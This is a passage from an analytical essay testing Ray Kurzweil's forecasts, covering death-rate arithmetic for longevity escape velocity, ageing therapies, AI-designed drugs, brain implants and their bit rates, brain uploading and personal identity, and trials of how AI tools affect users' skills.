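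Death rates have fallen far more slowly in the past. The American death rate, adjusted for the changing ages of the population, fell from 1,446 per 100,000 people in 1950 to 715 in 2019, an average of 1% a year. Between 2010 and 2019, it fell only half as fast. Kurzweil counted a drop in heart disease deaths among his successful predictions, but even that was only about 3% a year, for a single disease in a good period.

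A single good year can also mislead. In 2022 the American death rate fell by 9% and life expectancy rose by 1.1 years, because far fewer people died of COVID-19 than in 2021. A rise that fast literally counts as escape velocity, even though life expectancy was still lower than in 2019. Anyone who announces escape velocity from one or two years' figures should have to rule out a recovery of this kind.

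### The longest-lived populations

The United States is a poor test of what medicine can do, since drug overdoses and obesity have held its life expectancy down. In a 2024 study in the journal Nature Aging, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues examined whether gains in life expectancy were speeding up or slowing down. They used death records from 1990 to 2019 for eight countries with some of the world's longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States.

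The gains had mostly slowed. 24 Канал reports that life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, or 2.7 months a year. By the arithmetic above, that equals death rates falling about 2% a year, a quarter of the speed required. Each additional year of life expectancy also took a larger reduction in deaths than the one before, because rich countries have few deaths of small children left to prevent, and saving an 85-year-old may add six years to a life, compared with perhaps 80 for a small child.

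Olshansky and his colleagues estimated that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100. They concluded that radical life extension, meaning a gain of about three years a decade, was implausible this century unless scientists could markedly slow biological ageing. Kurzweil expects more than three times that gain. Olshansky has since called escape velocity "voodoo demography".

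The study is strong evidence against reaching escape velocity by continuing to treat one disease after another. It is much weaker evidence about treatments that would slow ageing itself, because nobody in those countries had received one. This is the main reply from people who favour life extension, and *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) made it three years before the study. Blagosklonny accepted that the maximum human lifespan wasn't increasing. But restricted diets, the drug rapamycin and genetic changes all postpone the diseases of old age in animals, and so extend their maximum lifespan. In his view, ordinary medicine keeps people alive longer while they are ill, whereas a treatment for ageing would delay the illnesses.

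The reply doesn't really contradict Olshansky, who included the same exception in his conclusion and supports research on slowing ageing. Both sides could agree that existing medicine will not outrun ageing and that a new kind of treatment might. They disagree about how likely such a treatment is and how soon it could arrive.

### Treatments that act on ageing itself

Biology gives some grounds for hope. Mice live for about two years and Greenland sharks for centuries, so no universal law sets how fast animals age. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay in favour of longer lives, points out that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm.

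*Will we ever achieve immortality?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains why the human rate may be hard to change. Evolution favours genes that help an animal to reproduce, even if they harm it later. Some of the genes that promote growth or prevent cancer in youth contribute to ageing later, so altering them could also do harm. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest documented life, and Ramakrishnan thinks people are unlikely to live much longer than that unless somebody changes the biology of ageing.

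Results in worms may not transfer well to humans either. De Grey himself argued that restricting calories should extend life by a much smaller proportion in long-lived species than in short-lived ones, perhaps adding not much more time in absolute terms. He placed his hopes in repairing the damage that accumulates with age, which he divided into seven types.

So far there is little evidence from humans. Some researchers are testing drugs that remove senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but still release substances that cause inflammation. Antipov reports some encouraging early results but no convincing proof that these drugs lengthen human life.

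Cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. A set of proteins called Yamanaka factors can return a cell to an embryo-like state. Researchers hope that a smaller dose or a modified set will make an old cell behave like a young one while keeping it a skin cell or an eye cell. According to *The 2026 Horizon of Life Extension and Mind Uploading* (2026), a blog post, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first human trial of such a treatment, ER-100, in early 2026. The treatment aims to restore vision in people with glaucoma by rejuvenating cells in the retina.

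If ER-100 works, it will be important evidence that doctors can partly reverse ageing in at least one human tissue. It won't show that anyone will live longer, because glaucoma causes blindness rather than death. Treating a whole body would also be far more dangerous than treating an eye, since cells that are reprogrammed too far can form tumours. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper whose authors include the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks, doubts that reprogramming can let people live as long as they like, partly because the body's systems are so closely connected that interfering with ageing is likely to cause harmful side effects.

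### What AI has added so far

AI has helped most at the start of drug development, when researchers look for a molecule worth testing. In November 2026, OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). This is impressive for models that weren't built specifically for biology. But a protein that binds to its target in a laboratory may still be toxic, fail to reach the right tissue, or reach it and do nothing for the disease.

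Some AI-designed drugs have gone further. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company had used AI to find both the drug's biological target and its molecule. In the trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is promising but could easily shrink in a larger trial, because this one was designed mainly to check safety and each of those two groups had fewer than twenty people.

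The wider record is mixed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is better than the industry's usual rate. About 40% had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is roughly the usual rate. The sample was small, but it suggests that AI became good at designing molecules with the right chemical properties before it became good at predicting which ones would help patients.

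Nobody has yet shown that an AI-designed drug lengthens human life. Steele lists some encouraging recent successes. In one trial, 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving cells grown from stem cells, and a personalised vaccine has had good results against melanoma. But these treat particular diseases, and he doesn't credit them to AI.

He turns to AI for what might come next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks the end of disease may be a decade or so away. Amodei's figure implies a tenfold acceleration. If death rates also fell ten times faster, the long-run American decline of 1% a year would become about 10%, above the 8.3% threshold. So the progress Amodei predicts would be enough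 for escape velocity if it happened and reached patients immediately.

A century of progress compressed into a decade would outrun ageing only for that decade. If death rates fell by 1% a year for a century, they would end up 63% lower, which is equivalent to making everyone nearly twelve years younger. That would be a wonderful result, but after the decade people's risk of death would start rising with age again unless AI delivered another century of progress.

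### How long proof would take

Even a perfect drug for ageing would take time to test. Suppose 20,000 people aged 60 join a trial, each with a 1% risk of dying in the first year, and half of them take the drug. The same formula gives the expected number of deaths in a group of 10,000.

| Time since the start | No drug | Drug slows ageing by a fifth | Drug stops ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 104 | 103 | 100 |
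| 5 years | 607 | 580 | 488 |
| 10 years | 1,471 | 1,343 | 952 |

After one year, the trial could not distinguish a drug that stopped ageing completely from a sugar pill. After five years, it could clearly detect that drug's effect, but not the effect of a drug that slowed ageing by a fifth, because two groups of this size could easily differ by 35 deaths by chance. Detecting the smaller effect with reasonable confidence would take about ten years, or longer if the volunteers were healthier than average, as they usually are.

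24 Канал takes the stricter view that if a treatment promises 20 extra years, researchers need evidence that people lived them, which could take decades. That is right for the full 20 years, although a very strong effect would show up sooner. Even a five-year trial would have to begin by 2027, with a drug that already stopped ageing, to report by 2032. According to Gefen, most work in the field is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and it often concerns one disease of old age rather than ageing as a whole.

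Kurzweil thinks such delays are over. When the Bessemer interviewer mentioned an often-quoted gap of about 19 years between research and medical practice, he replied that Moderna had delivered its COVID-19 vaccine in ten months. His example shows that institutions can move fast in an emergency, but the vaccine trial could finish quickly because people were catching the virus every day. Researchers testing an ageing drug have to wait for their volunteers to grow old.

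### Simulated patients

In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, an extract from his 2024 book, Kurzweil (2024) predicts that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some of the key evidence on safety and effectiveness in hours rather than years. Simulated trials could include far more patients than real ones, with every combination of age, ancestry and other illnesses. He accepts that a simulation might miss something and make a dangerous drug appear safe, and he expects political uncertainty and resistance from regulators. But he thinks the technology will prevail because it works and because delay also causes deaths.

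He is right that people die because trials are slow, and simulation could help without replacing trials. Researchers could use it to choose doses and to abandon hopeless drug candidates before testing them on people. It is harder to build a simulator that can predict how a new drug will affect someone over twenty years.

His favourite precedent is AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein shapes by the million. Before it could do so, people had already worked out about 170,000 by hand, as he told Science Friday, and DeepMind used these to train the program and check its answers. No comparable archive exists for drugs that slow human ageing, because nobody has yet found a drug that works. Without such data to test a simulator against, regulators would have a better reason than bureaucratic habit for refusing to rely on it.

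Researchers might be able to judge a treatment sooner by using blood tests or other measures that change before people die. Doctors already treat lower cholesterol as a sign that a heart drug is working, and they trust it because earlier trials counted heart attacks and deaths. Tests of "biological age" would need the same kind of evidence before researchers could treat a better score as a sign of a longer life.

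In Kurzweil's plan, the drugs of the 2020s only have to keep people alive until the 2030s, when medical nanorobots will destroy pathogens in the bloodstream and take over some of the work of failing organs. He expects the nanorobots to overcome most disease and ageing by the end of that decade. Nobody has built such a machine, so even if a good ageing drug arrived in 2032, his plan would still need a second, much harder invention to keep death rates falling.

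Younger people can wait longer for treatments than Kurzweil, who is 78. Steele points out that the average person in a rich country is about 40 and has roughly forty years left, enough time for several generations of treatments. A drug that slowed ageing by a fifth and was proven to work in the 2040s would still reach most of these younger people before they became frail.

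## Checking the claim that brains will merge with machines

Kurzweil expects nanorobots to repair organs and, in the 2030s, to link the neocortex to the cloud. His date for the Singularity depends on that link.

Elon Musk has a different reason for joining brains to computers. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), quotes him as saying in 2018 that Neuralink exists to let people live in symbiosis with AI, and that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Musk assumes that the mind is already fast and needs a better connection, so a device could do what he wants without making people any cleverer. Kurzweil wants to enlarge the mind, which is much harder.

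### From electrode to cursor

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode has to sit very close to a neuron to pick them up. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had left paralysed from the neck down, became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The motor cortex can keep producing commands after an injury stops them from reaching the muscles.

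The implant measures the activity at each electrode many times a second and sends the results to a computer. To calibrate it, the user watches a cursor move and tries to move along with it. Some neurons fire more when the user means to go right, others when the user means to go up. A program called a decoder learns these relationships. In its simplest form, it calculates the cursor's horizontal speed, v, as

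v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the firing rate at one electrode, compared with its usual level, and each w is a weight learned during calibration. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. Modern decoders are often neural networks, but they do the same job. The method needs very little understanding of the brain, because the decoder only has to find signals that reliably accompany an attempted movement. For the same reason, its success doesn't show that anyone can read thoughts in general.

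Speech implants record from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and voice box. As the user tries to talk, a neural network estimates which of the roughly 40 sounds of English they are attempting, and a language model chooses the most likely words. Progress in AI has therefore helped users directly. But the decoder has to learn from each new user's brain signals. *A new path for brain-to-speech tech*, from Duke University School of Medicine, calls this a major barrier to making the devices widely available.

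A newer method turns brain signals directly into a voice, without decoding them into words first. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis have cut the delay to 10 milliseconds. A former singer who had lost her voice to ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, used the system to sing a scale. Listeners understood 94% of another patient's words, but only after the team reanalysed his recordings, so the figure still needs to be confirmed in live conversation.

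### Who has an implant, and what it does for them

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), including seven Britons whose operations UCLH Biomedical Research Centre describes in *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

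The most impressive results for speech come from one man with ALS, Casey Harrell, who has four small electrode arrays from the UC Davis team. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that Harrell has used them at home for about two years without researchers present, and that he works full time. In an earlier preprint, the team reported his speed as about 56 words a minute. A Stanford patient had already reached 62 words a minute in 2023, but that system got roughly one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. Harrell's system is much more accurate than the Stanford one, but no faster.

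Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first long-term participant, a Michigan woman in her sixties, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company quoted two of her sentences that the system had decoded perfectly. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than two years of daily use.

Synchron's surgeons avoid opening the skull by passing a mesh tube carrying electrodes through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. According to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026), the company was preparing in June for a pivotal trial this year. On 12 November it stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device because of problems with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that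 Synchron paused voluntarily and had found no safety hazard. One of its ten first-generation patients has had the device for more than five years.

| Group | Position of the electrodes | Electrodes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Inside the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 |
| UC Davis (Harrell) | Inside the cortex | 256 | 1 |
| Paradromics | Inside the cortex | 421 | 1 long-term |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel | 16 | 10, first generation |
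| Precision Neuroscience | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | 37 by April 2025, all temporary |
| NeuCyber, Beijing | On the membrane around the brain | 128 | 3 by March 2025 |
| Merge Labs | Plans to use molecules and ultrasound | None | None announced at its launch in January 2026 |

In March 2025, another Chinese group, in Shanghai, gave an implant to a man who had lost all four limbs, and within weeks he was playing chess and racing games. Fewer than 100 people worldwide had brain-computer interfaces that year, according to The Debrief.

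The hardware is still fragile. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of the threads had pulled out of his brain, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to recover the lost performance. Alexander writes in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that companies now have to collect evidence of long-term safety and everyday usefulness.

None of these groups has announced an implant for healthy people. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* invites people with paralysis or severe speech loss, with a trial for vision loss to follow. Precision tested its film of electrodes on patients who were already having brain surgery. In one well-known exception, the neurologist Phil Kennedy, a pioneer of speech implants, paid a surgeon in Belize in 2014 to put electrodes into his own healthy brain because he couldn't get enough research data from patients. Swelling left him temporarily unable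 to speak. The electrodes gave him no new ability, and after he had recorded from them for several weeks, doctors had to remove much of the equipment because the wound would not heal.

### Below the healthy level

An implant helps a patient if it improves on what the patient could do before. Arbaugh, for example, had been using a stick in his mouth to tap a screen. To judge a claim of enhancement, we have to compare the implant with what healthy people can do, and so far implants do worse. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Harrell's 56 words a minute is about a third of a comfortable speaking rate.

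Devices that need no surgery do much worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a system of this kind, worn as a headband. Its users reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second, and the same people reached 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. (The task differed from Neuralink's, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

A cursor implant could plausibly overtake the mouse within a few years, since the gap is small. That would be a real gain in capacity, but hardly enough to justify brain surgery for a healthy office worker. It would also only improve how people send commands out of the brain. Kurzweil's merger requires sending information in as well, which has had less success so far. Cochlear implants are the great exception, having restored useful hearing to more than a million people with at most a couple of dozen electrodes each. When Zheng and Meister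 reviewed retinal implants, every recipient was still legally blind, and the main manufacturers had gone out of business, leaving their hardware in people's eyes. In a trial published in 2025, a newer retinal chip meaningfully improved letter reading for 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year, although their sight stayed far below normal.

All of these devices send the brain crude sensations, which it learns to interpret. Nobody has sent a fact or a skill into a human brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains why a skill may be particularly hard to send. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of corrected mistakes. The same pattern would produce the wrong movements if it were copied into someone with different hands. Stimulation might help people learn the piano faster, but they would probably still have to practise.

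### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument assumes that the mind produces far more than the mouth or fingers can deliver. Zheng and Meister tested this by estimating how much information people actually handle when they do things. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A fast typist writes two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the rate is

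2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Fingers may limit how fast a typist works, so researchers also looked at tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One champion did it in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. The record for memorising strings of ones and zeros works out at 4.9 bits a second. People aren't much faster when they only have to take something in, as they should be if the body were the bottleneck.

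The figure of ten bits a second is rounded. The same review gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. Much of the difference for speech comes from how the bits are counted, because at one bit per character, 160 spoken words a minute is only 13 bits a second. But even 50 bits a second would be tiny compared with the roughly one billion that the senses collect. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate at about 10 bits a second with an implant, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

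Some objections to this estimate are stronger than others. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told *The New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting these signals would greatly increase the total. But Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, which are the ones Musk wants to speed up.

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has an interest in the answer, defends high-capacity implants on other grounds in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He points out that a speed camera needs a detailed picture to read the few characters on a number plate, and an implant may likewise have to record a great deal of brain activity to extract 10 useful bits. He also argues that people value more than their decisions. Someone throwing a ball into one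 of two hoops makes a one-bit choice, but nobody would enjoy the game if a robot made the throw. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't support Musk, and Angle himself grants that the low figure undermines the idea that a slow body holds back a fast mind.

Jiang raises an objection that could still support Musk's claim. Every measurement so far comes from people using their natural bodies, so experiments may have missed a faster stream of thought. Jiang doubts that it would be much faster, but calls the size of the difference an open empirical question. He adds that reading more of the brain creates a new bottleneck. A better implant would also pick up words that the user considers and rejects, so the user would have to confirm which ones to send. Stanford researchers met this problem in 2025 when they decoded imagined speech. One of their solutions was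 a password that the user had to think before the system would start decoding.

The estimate is a weaker objection to Kurzweil's claim, because a low rate of output is little guide to the quality of thought. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so a grandmaster and a beginner both produce about five bits per move, though the grandmaster's moves are far better. Extra neurons in the cloud might improve a person's choices without speeding them up. Still, by Zheng and Meister's figures, a single neuron in the cortex can already transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, and the cortex has some 16 billion neurons. They do not know why so many neurons produce so little output, and until someone does, it is hard to say what adding more would achieve.

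People can already use AI without surgery, and a short spoken request can set off hours of work by a machine. Someone who can't keep up with an AI system is usually slowed by having to understand and judge its output, and a faster connection to the brain would not obviously help with that.

### From a thousand electrodes to 16 billion neurons

Forecasters often project implant technology forward as though it were another computer chip. Neuralink's device has about 1,000 electrodes. Reaching one for every neuron in the neocortex would take

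log₂(16,000,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 24 doublings

At one doubling a year, 24 doublings would take 24 years. But in 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled only about every seven years. At that pace, 24 doublings would take nearly 170 years.

One electrode per neuron may be far more than anyone needs. Arbaugh controls a cursor with signals from a tiny sample of the neurons in his motor cortex. For Kurzweil's purposes, one electrode for each of the 300 million pattern recognisers he describes might be enough.

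| Target | Doublings | Date if electrodes double every year | Date if they double every seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million electrodes | 10 | 2036 | 2096 |
| 300 million, one per pattern recogniser | 18 | 2044 | 2153 |
| 16 billion, one per neuron | 24 | 2050 | 2194 |

Cutting the target by a factor of about 50 brings the date forward by six years on the fast curve and 41 years on the slow one, but choosing the fast curve over the slow one brings it forward by more than a century. Neither curve is fast enough to meet Kurzweil's date of the 2030s. To reach even 300 million by the end of 2039, the number of electrodes would have to double about every eight and a half months.

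The history of human implants is closer to the slow curve. In 2004 the first patient in the BrainGate trials received 96 electrodes, and 20 years later Arbaugh received 1,024, so the number doubled about every six years. Electrode counts may be growing faster in the laboratory. In 2025 engineers at Columbia University described a chip with 65,536 electrodes, although it could record from only 1,024 of them at a time.

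Every wire pushed into the cortex also displaces some of the tissue it is meant to read, a physical problem that transistors never had. In November 2026 Neuralink received a patent on a way around this. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons grown outside the body and laid on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain and form the connections themselves. Electrodes or a camera would read them, and light would send signals back. If this worked in people, it could be the kind of successor technology that Kurzweil's theory relies on, but a patent only describes an invention and isn't evidence that it will work in a human brain.

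### Robots in the capillaries

Kurzweil expects nanorobots, not wires, to merge brains with machines. They would have to fit through capillaries little wider than a red blood cell, which is about 8 micrometres across. The smallest robots that carry their own computer, described in 2025 by teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan, can swim, sense temperature and follow simple programs. But they measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, so one of them would block a capillary.

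Other researchers have made their devices small by leaving out the computer. A group at MIT led by Deblina Sarkar attached electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices into an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers powered them with light to stimulate nearby neurons. This is the closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's idea, and it got electronics into a brain without surgery. But the devices only stimulate neurons and don't record their activity or exchange messages with a computer, and the experiment hasn't been done in people.

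A working version would also need power for billions of devices and a way to get their data out. If each of 16 billion neurons produced 10 bits a second, the equipment would have to send 160 billion bits a second out of the head without heating the brain. That rate is about 600 times the download speed that Zimmer gives for a typical American home. Engineers may solve each of these problems, but nobody can predict when by extending a trend, because no such machine has been built yet.

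### Maps and copies of brains

Uploading would run the whole brain as software instead of linking it to a machine. It starts with a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and trace each neuron from slice to slice. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

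Brain mapping has progressed quickly by the standards of biology. In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. In 2025 another mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing more than 500 million synapses, after recording the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. The images of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes. The whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so scanning it the same way would produce roughly 1.7 billion terabytes of images.

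The finished description could be far smaller. Zheng and Meister estimate that about 50 terabytes would be enough to record the strength of every synapse in a human brain. But those strengths are hard to get from the images. A microscope shows where a synapse is and how large it is, but it doesn't directly show how strongly one neuron affects another, how chemicals circulating in the brain alter that effect, or how the synapse would change with learning. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet written a program that reproduces all of the worm's behavior.

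Partial models can work surprisingly well. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly connectome into a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. So wiring alone explains some behaviour. However, the simulation didn't learn, and it had no hunger or other internal states to change how it responded. An upload would need both learning and internal states to resemble a person.

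*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, which Shiu also worked on, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. AI could make such a small field much more productive, and faster tracing would bring a complete mouse connectome closer. Kurzweil, however, expects nanorobots to copy the contents of a living person's brain by the early 2040s. Every connectome so far has come from dead tissue, so his forecast depends on both a successful science of emulation and the nanorobots.

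### Whether the copy would be the same person

Suppose all of this worked, and a computer ended up with a particular woman's memories and character. Kurzweil argues that she could survive the move if it happened gradually. A surgeon replaces a small damaged part of her brain with a device that does the same job. Nobody would say she had died, just as nobody says that of a patient who receives a cochlear implant. The surgeon then replaces another part, and another, until no biological tissue is left. He concludes that the machine at the end must still be her, because she didn't stop being herself at any step. Kurzweil adds that the body already replaces most of its matter over time. In his view, a person is a pattern that persists while its material changes.

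The main objection is that a pattern can exist twice. If a scanner copied the woman's brain without harming her, two people would have the same memories, one in the chair and one in the computer. They could then disagree, and one could die while the other lived. They can't both be the same person as the woman who sat down, because then they would be the same person as each other. She would have little reason to let somebody kill her just because the copy was running well. Yet the copy might match, neuron for neuron, the machine that gradual replacement would have produced. Kurzweil acknowledges this tension, and prefers the gradual route because it never creates a second person.

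Removing the rival doesn't prove that she survives. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Her consciousness might likewise fade during the replacement if it depends on something about living tissue that the devices don't reproduce.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people worry too much about identity, and should care instead about whether someone in the future will have the right kind of continuity with their memories, intentions and character. If he is right, waking up as a copy could be about as good as ordinary survival, even if it isn't strictly survival. Anyone who disagrees will find it hard to settle the matter by asking the upload, because engineers would have designed it to respond exactly as the original person would. It would therefore say it was that person whether or not this was true.

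## Measuring what today's AI does to the abilities of its users

Nobody has merged a human brain with a computer, but Kurzweil says enhancement has already begun, because phones and search engines extend the brain from outside the body. If he is right, the AI models that people now use for writing, coding and research extend the brain much further. Two philosophers set out a careful version of this argument before smartphones existed.

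### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, asked where the mind stops and the world begins. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. But Otto relies on his notebook just as Inga relies on her memory, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason why it should matter that the notebook is outside his skull. They concluded that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that part of his mind is in the notebook. As Gertler explains, they made a similar argument about thinking, so a calculator that someone always carries and regularly uses may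 be part of how that person thinks.

They counted an object as part of the mind only if it met certain conditions, which Otto's notebook does. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he wrote down its contents because he had already accepted them as true. A phone's contact list comes close to meeting these conditions. A chatbot fits them less well, because it produces answers that its user has never seen before and would be unwise to trust automatically. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places generative AI somewhere between a person's own intended creation and an extension of the mind. For example, when a program finishes a writer's sentence and she keeps the ending, she has neither composed it nor looked up something she stored.

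Clark is relaxed about this. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts. Even if he is right that a mind can include such parts, it does not follow that they improve it. Otto with his notebook finds the museum no better than Inga does without one. Clark's argument also makes dependence more serious. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, losing it is a kind of brain damage, and so is losing access to an AI model when its maker withdraws it.

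### Three measures that can disagree

To find out whether AI makes people more capable, researchers can measure how well people perform with it, how well they perform once it is removed, and whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Suppose one group of trainees practises a skill for a year without AI, a similar group practises with an AI that gives answers, and researchers then set everyone 100 problems.

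| Who solves the problems | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Trainees who practised without AI | 65 |
| Trainees who practised with AI, using it | 85 |
| The same trainees with the AI switched off | 55 |
| The AI alone | 90 |

The AI raises the trainees' performance by 20 points while they use it and lowers their own ability by 10 points. The trainees and the AI together also score 5 points below the AI alone. This could happen even if they corrected 4 of the AI's 10 wrong answers, because if they also overruled 9 of its right answers, the total would be 90 + 4 − 9 = 85.

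A company could truthfully advertise a 20-point gain from a product that leaves its users less skilled and performs better without them. Even if the trainees always had the AI, Kurzweil would still have to explain what they add.

### Performance with the tool

There is strong evidence that AI improves people's performance while they use it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2024 meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that using AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors detected at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a similar benefit in everyday practice, from a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals.

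Scientists also report large gains. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI seems to have helped scientists produce hypotheses faster than they could test them, so the hours saved may not lead to a proportional increase in discoveries.

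The seven hours are also the users' own estimate, from a study that Google helped to carry out. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to time people instead of asking them. The survey also didn't test whether the scientists had become better at science.

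### Tutors and exams

Exams without AI give a better measure of what people have learned. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom practised maths with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without it. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. They scored 127% higher than the students without AI in practice, but about the same on the exam.

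AI tutors have produced lasting gains elsewhere. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half the classes to use a Gemini tutor in half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned each lesson, put students in pairs to work with the tutor, and then led a class discussion. An outside firm wrote and gave the tests. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.

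The result is encouraging but imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. The other classes had neither the tutor nor its tablets and computers, so some of the gain may have come from the novelty of the devices or from working in pairs. Stronger students also benefited more. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started equally far below average only about 0.06.

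In Tennessee the gains were much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen grades used the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, during daily remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo asked guiding questions instead of giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what other research would predict for Khan Academy without the AI.

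Almost all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for "a keen, engaged student" but that most students didn't use it that way. The trial is therefore good evidence about what happens when a school makes an AI tutor available, but weak evidence about how well the tutor teaches.

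### The university trial that went wrong

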